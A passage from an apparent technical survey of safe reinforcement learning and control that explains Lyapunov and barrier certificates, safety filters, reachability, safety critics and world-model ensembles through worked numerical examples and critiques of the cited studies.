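Here u is the action, m is a rough model derived from physics, and g is the model's unknown error. A Gaussian process learns g from measurements and gives a confidence interval for x′, which limits how high v can be after the step.

Take v(x) = x² again, with the machine at x = 1, where v is 1. If the predicted next state is 0.8 ± 0.1, the machine will end up between 0.7 and 0.9, so v will be at most 0.81 and the action passes. If the prediction is 0.8 ± 0.3, the next state might be 1.1, where v is 1.21, so the learner has to refuse the action.

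The algorithm uses a simpler, more cautious bound. It multiplies half the width of the interval by L, the steepest slope of v, and adds the result to v at the predicted state. If x can range from −2 to 2, the slope of x² reaches 4, so the bound for the first prediction is 0.64 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.04, and the action would now fail. But between 0.7 and 0.9 the slope is at most 1.8, which gives 0.82. The researchers used local slopes like this in their experiment, which sped up exploration considerably.

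Both versions of the example leave out another margin. A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. To cover the states in between, each grid point must satisfy a stricter condition:

highest possible v(x′) < v(x) − Mτ, where M = L·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L

L_f limits how fast the next state changes with the current state and action, and L_π limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state. If L is 2 and the other two constants are 1, M is 6. With τ = 0.01, the highest possible v must be below 0.94, so the action in the example, at 0.81, still passes. With τ = 0.05, the limit falls to 0.70 and the same action fails.

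Near the goal, the condition fails even when the learner knows exactly how the machine moves. If the machine always moves from x to exactly 0.8x, the condition with τ = 0.01 holds only for states more than about 0.41 from the goal. Closer in, v falls by less than the condition requires. The method therefore needs a safe seed, which is an initial policy already known to be stable near the goal, and counts that policy's actions there as having passed.

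### Learning without leaving the region

The learner then repeats four steps:

1. It adjusts the policy to lower the expected cost, with a penalty wherever v might not fall enough.
2. It finds the largest c for which every grid point in the level set passes the check under the new policy.
3. It lists the combinations of state and action inside that level set for which v after the step is at most c, even in the worst case.
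4. It picks the combination whose result is most uncertain, uses the current policy to bring the machine to that state, tries the action and updates the Gaussian process.

The third step allows actions that the second rules out. Suppose c is 1.5. The action that might raise v from 1 to 1.21 cannot be part of the policy, but the learner can safely try it for one step and then return to the policy, because the machine would land in a region from which the policy can bring it back. Each result narrows the intervals nearby, which lets more grid points pass and may allow a larger c.

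In an earlier version, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues kept the policy fixed and only measured the region where it could be trusted. The 2017 algorithm can also improve the policy, which enlarges the region further. If an update shrinks the region instead, the learner can go back to the previous policy.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine never leaves the true region of attraction and the learner eventually explores everything that any learner with the same assumptions could safely explore to a given accuracy. It assumes that the machine's state is fully observable and its motion is deterministic. It also relies on Gaussian process intervals, which require a kernel and a norm that are difficult to choose.

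The researchers tested a practical version, without the exploration guarantee, on balancing a simulated pendulum upright. The motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle. The rough model had too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and worked only in a small region. The learner trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units as its policy. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

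This run used β = 2, so the guarantee for all grid points at once does not apply. The result shows only that the procedure can work on a small problem with a moderately wrong model.

### Finding a candidate and checking it

The method requires a suitable v. For a mechanical system, the sum of kinetic and potential energy is often a good candidate. Another is the value function from reinforcement learning, which here gives the total future cost of following the policy from a state. This total equals the cost of the current step plus the value of the next state, so if every step before reaching the goal has a positive cost, the value must fall at each of those steps.

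That argument assumes no discounting. With a discount factor γ, the value at the next state is (v(x) − r)/γ, where r is the cost of the step. If γ is 0.9 and v(x) is 10, the value falls only if r is greater than 1. A discounted value function therefore has to pass the check like any other candidate.

A neural network can also learn v. A training program adjusts the network until v falls at a large sample of states, but this proves nothing about the states in between. A separate program, the verifier, then calculates limits on the network's output over whole boxes of states, and splits any box where those limits don't settle whether v falls. If it finds a state where v does not fall, that state is added to the training data and the process starts again. If it shows that v falls throughout the region, the certificate is proved for the model the verifier used. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A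 Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, still count the validity of learned Lyapunov functions as an open problem, because networks only approximate the right function and conditions may change after training.

The number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per axis, a pendulum with an angle and a speed needs 10,000 points. A machine with six state variables needs a trillion, which would take more than 11 days at a million checks per second. Halving the grid spacing in six dimensions multiplies the work by 64. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that speed is not critical, because the machine can keep using its last certified policy during the calculation. They suggest a grid that is fine only where it has to be, and a verifier that splits boxes works in a similar way, but neither method removes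 the exponential growth.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

A Lyapunov function proves that a machine will reach a particular goal. Often a designer only wants the machine to stay out of trouble. A barrier function b is positive in the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. It may fall, but only slowly when it is already low:

rate of change of b ≥ −α(b)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge, b may not fall at all, so the machine cannot cross.

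*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruise-control example with b = z − 1.8v, where z is the distance to the car ahead and v is now the car's own speed. If the car is driving at 20 m/s, 40 meters behind a car going 15 m/s, then b is 4. The closing gap lowers b by 5 per second, and braking at k m/s² raises it by 1.8k per second. If we choose α(b) = b, the condition is −5 + 1.8k ≥ −4, so the car must brake at 0.56 m/s² or more. If the gap shrinks to 36 meters at the same speeds, b is 0 and the car must brake at 2.78 m/s² or more.

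A safety filter applies this rule to every action the learner proposes. If the learner proposes braking at 1 m/s² when b is 4, the filter lets the action through. If it proposes accelerating, the filter replaces the action with the nearest one that satisfies the condition, which is braking at 0.56 m/s². Because the filter determines the final action, the learner can be any program, including an untrained neural network. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) showed how to write the search for an action as a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve fast enough for real-time control. The same program can include a Lyapunov condition that pushes the machine toward its goal.

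With a learned model, the filter uses the lowest rate of change within the model's margin of error. If the predicted rate could be off by 0.5, the car has to brake at 0.83 m/s² instead of 0.56. As more data reduce the margin of error, the filter requires less braking.

Another kind of filter uses a safe set directly and usually intervenes only when the machine reaches the set's edge. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) turn such a set into a barrier function by measuring how close the state is to the edge relative to the size of the set. One setting then determines how early the filter intervenes. They also train a fast approximation of the filter, but their guarantee covers only the exact version.

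### When no action passes

If the car in the example could brake at no more than 2 m/s², no action would satisfy the condition at a gap of 36 meters, so the filter would have no action to select. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests for machines with linear behavior in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Designers can use these tests to find out in advance where such conflicts can arise. Filters can also cause a deadlock, where a robot stays safe but stops making progress, for example because an obstacle stands exactly between it and its target. Kushwaha and Biron list both problems as unsolved for barrier methods in reinforcement learning.

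Even when the machine is strong enough, a filter can fail to find an acceptable action if the learner knows so little about its controls that every action might make b fall too fast. Most methods then switch to a backup controller already proved safe. Capone and colleagues instead apply the action that would give b the highest rate of change if the model's most optimistic estimate were right. Their algorithm then measures the result, updates the Gaussian process and checks the filter again.

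This seems to contradict the whole idea of certifying actions first. It can work because the algorithm begins experimenting while the machine is still some distance from the edge, and the state can change only at a limited speed. That leaves time for a certain number of measurements. The theorem says that if the learner can measure fast enough, then with high probability it will find an action that passes before the time runs out. (The inequality for the sampling time appears in the paper the wrong way round, as a minimum instead of a maximum.)

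Capone and colleagues ran the cruise control for a simulated 100 seconds with no prior model, apart from ten data points that they used to tune the kernel. The filter often had no solution at first, but after about six seconds it no longer needed experiments, and b never fell below zero. A simulated drone no longer needed experiments after about two seconds. In these runs, the method could take a new measurement every hundred-thousandth of a second. They also ran 100 simulations at each of several sampling rates. When measurements were less frequent, the method sometimes failed, though less often than random experiments did.

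The method needs no prior model of how the machine responds to its controls, but it still requires the designer to know a lot about the machine. The designer has to supply a valid barrier function and guarantee that, in every state, some action satisfies the function's condition by a margin.

### Working backward from failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the safe region, so the designer doesn't have to guess a function. For each state, it finds how close the machine would ever come to failure under the best possible controls and the worst disturbances the model allows. Yang and colleagues' danger score applies similar worst-case reasoning to models that list several possible results.

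Suppose a car is 20 meters from a wall, moving at 10 m/s, and its brakes should slow it by 3 m/s². It would stop after 16.7 meters, 3.3 meters from the wall. If the slope of the road and other unknown influences could reduce its braking by 1 m/s², it would need 25 meters, so the state is unsafe. If measurements then showed that these influences never reduce braking by more than 0.3 m/s², the stopping distance would be at most 18.5 meters and the state would be safe again.

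The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes using a Gaussian process to estimate the range of disturbances from past observations. Solving a differential equation then gives a safety value and the safest control for each state. The learner may take any action while the value stays above a threshold, but the safest control replaces the learner's choice when the value falls below it. Solving the equation on a grid leads to the same growth in the number of points, and an approximate solution weakens the guarantee.

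In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac and Akametalu (2017) tested this approach on a real drone. Their filter also takes over when new observations reduce confidence in the model, even if the calculated safety value is still good. The drone learned a suitable controller by trial and error without crashing, and when the researchers exposed it to a strong disturbance in flight, it backed away safely. Their safety model treated the drone as a point mass, which kept the calculation small.

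### Learning the barrier during deep reinforcement learning

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learn the barrier and the policy at the same time, for machines whose behavior is unknown and partly random. Their barrier function B is low in safe states and high in unsafe ones. It is at most η at the start, at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by no more than c per step on average. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then limited:

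P(unsafe) ≤ (η + cT)/ν

With η = 0.01, ν = 1 and c = 0.0005, the limit is 11% over 200 steps. Over 2,000 steps it is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

The algorithm labels the states it has visited as safe or unsafe and fits B to these labels. It then uses a kernel to estimate how much B rises on average after each action, with an allowance for error. If the barrier flags an action as unsafe, the algorithm fits a simple linear model to the last few steps and uses it to find the nearest action that should keep B at or below ν.

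The researchers ran the method on seven simulated tasks. The table gives how many times the learner broke the safety rule during training, the lower limit on the final policy's probability of staying safe, and the average cost of violations per test run.

| Task | Violations in training | Guaranteed probability of safety | Cost in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4,211 | 0.643 | 7.8 |
| Mountain car | 342 | 0.572 | 18.2 |
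| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Walker | 7,289 | 0.915 | 0 |
| Ant | 105,113 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 923 | 0.872 | 0 |

The new method's final policies did well on the larger tasks. On the ant, a four-legged robot, the method earned a reward of 5,820 with a cost of 0, while the best of four established algorithms earned 1,404 with a cost of 50. On the mountain car, two of those algorithms earned about the same reward as the new method at a lower cost.

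During training, however, the ant broke its rule more than 100,000 times, and about a tenth of those violations came after the halfway point. Majumdar and colleagues deliberately allow some violations, and they do not report how many occurred while the other algorithms were learning. Like the dead-end method, this one has to encounter unsafe states before it can recognize them, so it suits a simulator better than a real robot. The guaranteed probabilities also call for some caution, because the printed formula for c takes a minimum over states, whereas the guarantee requires a value large enough for every state.

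### A Lyapunov function for expected cost

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for something weaker. Their function L does not show that a machine stays in a safe region. It limits the expected total cost in a constrained MDP, where the learner has a budget for harm. For each state x with immediate cost d(x), the policy must satisfy

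d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x)

If L at the starting state is within the budget and this single-step inequality holds at every state, the expected total cost of the whole run is within the budget too.

To construct L, the method needs a baseline policy that already meets the budget. Suppose the budget is 5, the baseline has an expected cost of 2, and an average run lasts 100 steps. In the simplest version, the method spreads the unused 3 evenly over the run, so at each step the new policy may raise the expected cost by up to 0.03 compared with the baseline. The new policy then becomes the baseline, and the process repeats. If the learner knows the environment exactly, every policy it produces stays within the budget.

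In the main experiment, an agent crossed a grid of 25 by 25 cells in which up to half the cells were obstacles. Each step on an obstacle counted 1 toward a limit, which was typically 5. When the environment was known, the new methods always stayed within the limit, while the standard approach, which adds a penalty for obstacle steps to the reward, began to exceed it as obstacles became denser. In the experiments with learning, the learner started from a random policy instead of a safe one. Once it found a policy within the limit, all its later policies stayed within it too, but it had no such protection before then.

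An agent that hits five obstacles per run meets this standard, so the method is as unsuited to preventing catastrophes as any other limit on expected cost. The 2018 algorithms are also difficult to extend to continuous actions, such as how hard to brake, as *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, 2019) acknowledges.

### Planning a safe return several steps ahead

In model predictive control, a computer plans the next few steps, carries out the first and then plans again, instead of relying on a single function. For exploration, each plan has to end somewhere the machine can stay safe.

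*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a car whose dynamics are known but whose surroundings contain unknown obstacles. As in SafeMDP, the car visits only places certified as safe to reach and return from, but it can choose any of them where the confidence interval is at least ε wide, rather than always the most uncertain one. Each such measurement provides a minimum amount of information, and the total that can be gained grows only slowly with the number of measurements, so exploration ends after a finite number of them. The limit on that number does not depend on how finely the map is divided.

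If the machine's behavior is unknown, the plan has to track a set of possible states that widens at each step. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, require every set in the plan to stay within the limits and the last one to lie in a region where a backup controller is known to work. If the computer later finds no new plan, the machine can finish the old one and then switch to the backup controller.

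Jagdt and colleagues mainly make the computation faster. With N measurements, adding one more to an ordinary Gaussian process takes work proportional to N², and refitting the kernel takes work proportional to N³. The new method describes the unknown function with a fixed number M of sine and cosine waves, which reduces these to M² and M³. For 10,000 measurements and 200 waves, each update would take roughly 2,500 times less work. Earlier shortcuts of this kind lacked an error bound that holds for all states at once. They prove one by adding an allowance for the waves they leave out, though the proof still requires a bound on the RKHS norm.

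In 50 runs on a simulated pendulum, the faster model explored about as well as the full one and stayed within the limits. Its computing time hardly depended on the amount of data. The test was easy in one respect, because the rough model's mass of 0.149 kg was very close to the pendulum's actual 0.150 kg. The speed advantage may shrink for more complex machines, because the method needs more waves in higher dimensions. If it keeps all waves up to ten frequency steps from zero, it needs 21 in one dimension, about 4,200 in three and more than 5 million in six.

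### Sudden contact and missing causes

Most of these proofs assume that similar states and actions have similar results. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in a discontinuous system, a slight change in the policy can produce drastically different behavior. This problem arises in walking robots and robot hands whenever they touch something.

Suppose a robot's foot comes down at 1 m/s and stops when it hits the floor. If a one-millimeter difference in height decides whether it has landed by the next time step, its next speed changes by 1 m/s over that millimeter, and L_f has to be at least 1,000. In the earlier example, M would rise from 6 to about 4,000, and the grid would have to be about 670 times finer along every axis to keep the same margin. For a perfectly hard floor, no finite L_f is large enough. Engineers who know where contact occurs can model the motion before and after it separately,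 and check the jump between them on its own.

A wrong model does less harm if its errors show up in the data. The pendulum's rough model had the wrong mass and no friction, but both errors affected every swing, so the Gaussian process could learn them near the upright position. An error that has no effect inside the certified region is much more dangerous. For example, a drone on a ten-meter cable flies normally until the cable goes taut. Measurements taken only within eight meters fit a model without a cable just as well, and a learner using a smooth kernel may certify a flight to eleven meters. To prevent this, someone has to give the learner information about the cable.

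## Neural networks that learn to predict danger

A computer can check a pendulum's certificate on a grid because two numbers describe the pendulum's state. A color image of 48 by 64 pixels contains 9,216 numbers, and a grid with only two values for each would have too many points to check. Nobody can write a formula for what an image looks like just before a robot knocks something over. Researchers therefore train neural networks to predict danger from examples. They give up most of the proofs by doing this, and the examples usually have to include some failures.

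### Remembering past catastrophes

A network can forget a danger it has learned to avoid. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of each action from stored experience. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, its new experience contains no more examples of it. The old examples drop out of memory or become a tiny share of it, and the agent gradually returns to the same mistake. A large penalty for the catastrophe does not solve this, because the network forgets the penalty too.

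The simplest demonstration is a game in which a player moves left or right on a hill. Positions run from 0 to 1, each step earns a reward equal to the position, and a player who goes past either end falls off. An ordinary DQN soon learned to turn back before falling, but with more training its policy deteriorated until it always moved right.

The remedy was a second network, the fear model F, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within k steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm adds the last k states to a danger list and the earlier states of that run to a safe list. It trains F on equal numbers from both lists, so the dangerous examples never fade away. The DQN then learns from a lower target:

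target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and λ sets the strength of the fear. On the hill, λ was 40, so even an F of 0.1 subtracted 4 points, four times the highest possible reward for a step.

Because of the equal sampling, F is not a true probability. If a state makes up the same share of both lists, F should be about 50% for that state, even if only one state in a thousand leads to a catastrophe.

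A fear model with a small k can also warn too late. When the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, such a model sometimes gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling, so the researchers raised k to 20.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the video game *Asteroids*, agents with a fear model scored higher and lost fewer lives. In *Seaquest* they scored higher but lost about as many lives as before, perhaps because they were trading lives for points. They could do this because the method makes danger less attractive but never blocks an action.

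### Refusing actions with a safety critic

A safety critic is a network that estimates the danger of each action, so the learner can refuse an action before taking it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained theirs with this rule:

Q(s, a) ← I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · Q(s′, a′)

I(s) is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, γ is the discount factor, and a′ is the policy's next action. For each recorded step, training moves the network's estimate toward the right-hand side. Fatemi and colleagues used a similar rule in their dead-end method but assumed the best possible choices afterward. The critic's estimate is instead based on the learner continuing with its current policy, including the refusals.

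The learner draws several actions from its policy, discards any whose estimated risk, Q(s, a), is above a threshold ε, and picks from the rest, favoring those its policy prefers. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, which may still be dangerous.

Srinivasan and colleagues first trained the critic where failures did little harm, then kept it while the learner learned a harder task. In the first phase, the learner deliberately chose actions whose estimated danger was just below the threshold, which exposed the critic's mistakes near the threshold before failures could do more harm.

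All the tests were in simulation. A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 meters per second had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning with a critic, and about three times as often without one. A robot hand dropped a cube less often with a critic than with any other method tested, but an unconstrained learner became better at turning the cube.

The researchers also prove that every policy the learner uses in the second phase stays within the risk threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exactly right about everything in its training data. It also assumes that these data include every state and action the learner meets later, so the proof does not cover untried actions.

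Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deal with unfamiliar actions by overestimating their danger. They add a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

α · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's own actions)

Minimizing this term lowers the estimates for actions in the record and raises them for actions the current policy is likely to take. The two effects largely cancel for an action that is common in the record and likely under the policy. An action that the policy is likely to take but the record rarely contains gets a higher estimate.

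The learner draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. To pass, an action's estimate must fall below a threshold of (1 − γ)(χ − V), where χ is the permitted failure rate per run and V is the recent one. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and V = 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If V rises above χ, the threshold becomes negative, so no action can pass and the learner takes the least risky one it drew.

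In five simulated tasks, this method reduced the failure rate by up to half compared with earlier methods. Failures still occurred with χ set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with a suitable schedule for χ, the total number of failures grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. A hundred times as many steps would therefore lead to at most about ten times as many failures. This is acceptable for a robot arm that topples blocks, but not for a Mars rover, which would not survive a single failure.

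### Handing control to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a safety critic to switch between two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. If the critic's estimate of the danger of its proposed action is above a threshold, a recovery policy trained to reduce that estimate acts instead. The task policy then learns from the result as if its own proposed action had caused it. Without this relabeling, the task policy rarely completed its task.

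The critic first learns from recorded failures, which the researchers produced on purpose, for instance by steering toward the nearest obstacle. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out a block without toppling the others. The record had 20,000 steps, of which 363 contained a violation. The method still worked well with 1,000 steps but did much worse with fewer.

The researchers measured the ratio of successes to violations. In simulation, the ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles, it was about three times as high, based on three runs.

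They also checked whether the critic or the recovery policy had failed. In over 95% of violations in the block task, the recovery policy was already in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any violation, so the critic had failed to detect the danger each time.

The threshold can also allow an action when failure is certain, because a failure sure to happen in n steps has a value of only γⁿ. In a maze task with γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, a certain collision three steps away would score 0.125, so the task policy could go ahead. A larger γ gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too large a value spreads the estimated danger so widely that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

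### Recognizing a known danger in a new place

In these experiments, the learner mostly stayed in the environment where the critic had learned, or in a slightly changed version. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested agents in environments they had never seen. Each environment was a 5-by-5 grid with one goal and one lava cell. The environments had the same rules and differed only in layout. In the harder version, an agent saw only the 3-by-3 area around it and had to move to reveal the rest.

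After training on 1,000 grids, an ordinary DQN still entered the lava in some new grids, even though agents can perform perfectly on the grids they trained on. The researchers tried using an ensemble, which averaged the value estimates of nine DQNs trained separately from different random starting points. They also tried adding a catastrophe classifier, a network trained on recorded actions labeled by whether they had led straight into lava. If the classifier rejected an action, the agent considered the one with the next highest value, and if it rejected them all, the run ended.

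Both changes significantly reduced catastrophes, even with very few training grids. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent that used the classifier solved fewer new grids than the ordinary DQN, possibly because the classifier rejected too many safe actions.

The improvement did not carry over to *CoinRun*, a video game in which an agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. The researchers trained groups of five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Combining the five agents in a group by majority vote or averaging led to about as many catastrophes on new levels as using one agent alone. A likely reason is the delay between a mistake and its result. In the grids, an agent enters the lava one step after the wrong choice, but in *CoinRun* it may jump and land in the lava several steps later, unable to change course in the air.

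The ensemble was still useful as a warning. Kenton and colleagues used the average of the five agents' value estimates, and how much those estimates disagreed, to predict catastrophes on 1,000 new levels. After training on 10 levels, including the disagreement clearly improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels. A one-step warning leaves little time to intervene, and none if the agent is already in the air.

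The new environments all contained the same lava as the old ones, so these results concern recognizing a familiar danger in a new layout. That should be easier than recognizing a new kind of danger.

Training in more varied environments can help a learner judge unfamiliar ones. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained a model in several environments where failures were harmless, then had an agent use it to plan cautiously in a new environment with unknown dynamics. In tasks that included driving and moving objects, the agent earned more reward with fewer failures than agents using other adaptation methods.

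### Planning for the worst of several models

A safety critic gives each action a single number, which does not show whether the estimate is based on a thousand similar cases or none. More recent methods often learn a world model, a network that predicts the results of each action, so the learner can try out a plan in the model first. These methods train an ensemble of world models on the same data. The models tend to make the same predictions only where data are plentiful, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

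Suppose a plan's harm score must not exceed 5, and five models predict scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9. The average of 4.2 is within the limit, but a cautious learner uses the highest prediction and rejects the plan.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) bases exploration on this rule. In the first stage, the learner considers only policies whose expected cost stays within the budget under every plausible model. Among these, it runs the one expected to pass through the most uncertain states and actions. The new data rule out some models, which allows more policies. After a fixed number of runs, the learner begins to maximize reward under the same safety rule.

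Their theorem applies when the model is a Gaussian process, the learner starts with some policies known to be safe, and the usual limits on noise, slopes and the RKHS norm hold. With high probability, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every run, and the learner finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can safely reach. The number of exploration runs required is finite but can be enormous. It grows at least with the sixth power of run length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by 64 or more.

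Finding the worst case among infinitely many plausible models is generally intractable, so the practical version of ActSafe approximates it. Vignola and colleagues instead check a finite number of models, which they draw at random from the Gaussian process before learning begins. As data arrive, they adjust each model to stay within the current confidence intervals. The learner may run a policy only if its expected cost is below the budget by a margin under every sampled model.

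This is enough for safety if at least one sample is close to reality everywhere. If ζ is the largest error that this sample may have, the required margin is

ζ · √D · T² · C / σ

where D is the number of state variables, T is the number of steps in a run, C is the highest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With D = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.01, a margin of 1 allows an error of only 0.0000005.

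Getting one sample that close takes many draws. Even without the part of the formula that depends on ζ, a 95% chance of success with four state variables requires about 8,900 samples when the limit on the RKHS norm is 2, and about 240 trillion when it is 4. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, and find that far fewer samples are enough in practice. The proof therefore shows that the approach is sound, but doesn't guarantee that an actual experiment uses enough samples.

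Their learner pursues reward from the start, but each policy it tries must also encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the best expected reward already meets that minimum, the learner needs no extra exploration. It stops exploring when no safe policy would meet the minimum. On a simulated pendulum, it found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five runs only on exploration.

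Both groups tested their methods with Gaussian processes and with ensembles of neural networks:

| Version | What the theorem covers | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues, Gaussian process | Expected cost in every run | No cost in ten exploration runs on a pendulum and a cart-pole, but less reward than unsafe versions |
| As and colleagues, neural networks | Nothing for the ensemble used | Far fewer violations than older algorithms in Safety Gym, after an unprotected warm-up |
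| Vignola and colleagues, Gaussian process | Expected cost in every run | Cost limit met throughout on the same two tasks, in five repetitions |
| Vignola and colleagues, neural networks | Nothing for the ensemble used | A real model race car stayed safe and improved on its starting policy, in three repetitions |

The warm-up in the Safety Gym tests lasted 200,000 steps, during which violations did not count. According to As and colleagues, a network with random initial weights cannot keep a learner safe without some prior knowledge. The warm-up was less than 5% of all the data, but 200,000 steps would still be a lot of unprotected driving for a real vehicle.

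The race car made 60 decisions per second from 45 measurements and had to get past an obstacle made of tires. Its ensemble had already learned from recordings of real drives. A version that applied the cost limit only to the ensemble's average prediction had costlier collisions during training. (A related method, SOOPER, relies on a cautious policy supplied in advance.)

Like other limits on expected cost, these guarantees allow a rare disaster if its average cost stays within the budget. The learner also starts each run afresh, so somebody usually has to reset a real machine between runs. Vignola and colleagues list both as problems for future work.

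### Training a filter inside a learned model

A learner can also use a world model to train a safety filter. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, that repeats three steps:

1. It trains a model of the environment on the data collected so far.
2. It trains a filter in that model against the current control policy, until test runs with the filter stop getting longer.
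3. It trains a new control policy with the filter in place, and collects more data from the environment.

The filter can make many of its mistakes in the model rather than on the machine. But it trains against the previous control policy, so the new policy may propose actions the filter has never had to handle. The next round of training can correct this only after the new policy has acted in the environment.

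When the input is a camera image, the world model usually compresses it into a short list of numbers called a latent state. A latent safety filter learns a safety value and a backup policy by applying Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to these latent states, using futures that the model predicts, so nobody has to write down the physics of an event such as a spill. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a latent safety filter that Nakamura and colleagues published in 2025 switches to the backup policy when it rejects an action, while a later version corrects the action smoothly.

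The predicted futures can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the model predicts that a robot close to failure will suddenly be in a safe position. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat the situation as harmless. The paper reports that filters can then miss new kinds of failure and even kinds that were in the training data. Recognizing known dangers in unfamiliar situations was still a problem six years after the tests by Kenton and colleagues.

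The paper's solution is to count unfamiliar predictions as failures. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and if its members disagree too much, the filter treats that state as unsafe. The filter then steers the robot away from both known failures and situations the model cannot predict. This also rules out safe actions that the robot has not yet tried, so someone has to collect data about them another way.

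*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts how cautious the filter is while the robot is running. After each step, the method compares the predicted latent state with the one computed from the new image. It uses the sizes of recent errors to set a range of plausible latent states, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that range. Like the online conformal method for SafeOpt, it adjusts only after errors occur, so the filter may still not be cautious enough just after a sudden change.

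A latent state can also leave out the danger. A world model is trained to predict the next latent state accurately, and it can do so while discarding information that matters for safety. If a robot's latent state doesn't record whether a cup is full, the filter cannot distinguish a safe tilt from a spill. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* therefore warns that a certificate for the latent state does not automatically hold for the real system. Designers can train the world model to predict safety labels as well, or add a separate network trained only on those labels, but both methods require examples of the danger.

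### How learners find a predictor's mistakes

Such examples are usually rare. In the block task, a critic that labeled every recorded step harmless would have been right 98% of the time while detecting none of the failures. Training on the failures more often, as the fear model does, increases their influence on the network, but it doesn't add kinds of failure that are missing from the record.

An ensemble has the same gap in its data. If five models each had an independent 20% chance of missing a hazard, all five would miss it only about once in 3,000 cases. But if they miss it because none of their data show it, they will probably all miss it. In the example of the drone on a cable, five networks trained only on flights where the cable stayed slack may all predict that the drone can fly freely beyond the cable's length. Unlike a Gaussian process with the usual kernels, an ensemble can remain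 confident far from its data.

Searching for reward makes these errors more dangerous. Suppose a rover considers 100 shortcuts that are all deadly but look faster than the safe route, and its critic has an independent 99% chance of detecting each danger. The chance that the critic misses at least one is 63%. If it misses one, a rover that picks the fastest route the critic allows will choose a deadly shortcut. Testing the critic on randomly chosen routes would make it look much safer than it is in use.

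## Using simulators, recorded data and related tasks as prior knowledge

A danger missing from a learner's own experience may still appear in a simulator, in recordings of other machines or in a similar task. Before the learner takes its first real action, this knowledge rules out some of the ways its environment might behave, so the learner has fewer possible dangers to guard against.

Suppose a rover's route crosses ten meters of sand, and its battery can turn the wheels enough to drive 14 meters on firm ground. If the wheels might slip by up to 40%, the rover could need 16.7 meters of wheel travel, so it must not cross. If a simulator predicts that slip never exceeds 25%, the rover needs at most 13.3 meters and may cross without measuring anything first. But if the simulator is wrong and the real slip is 35%, the rover needs 15.4 meters and gets stranded. Prior knowledge permits more actions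 by ruling out some possibilities, and the learner has no protection if one of those possibilities is true.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

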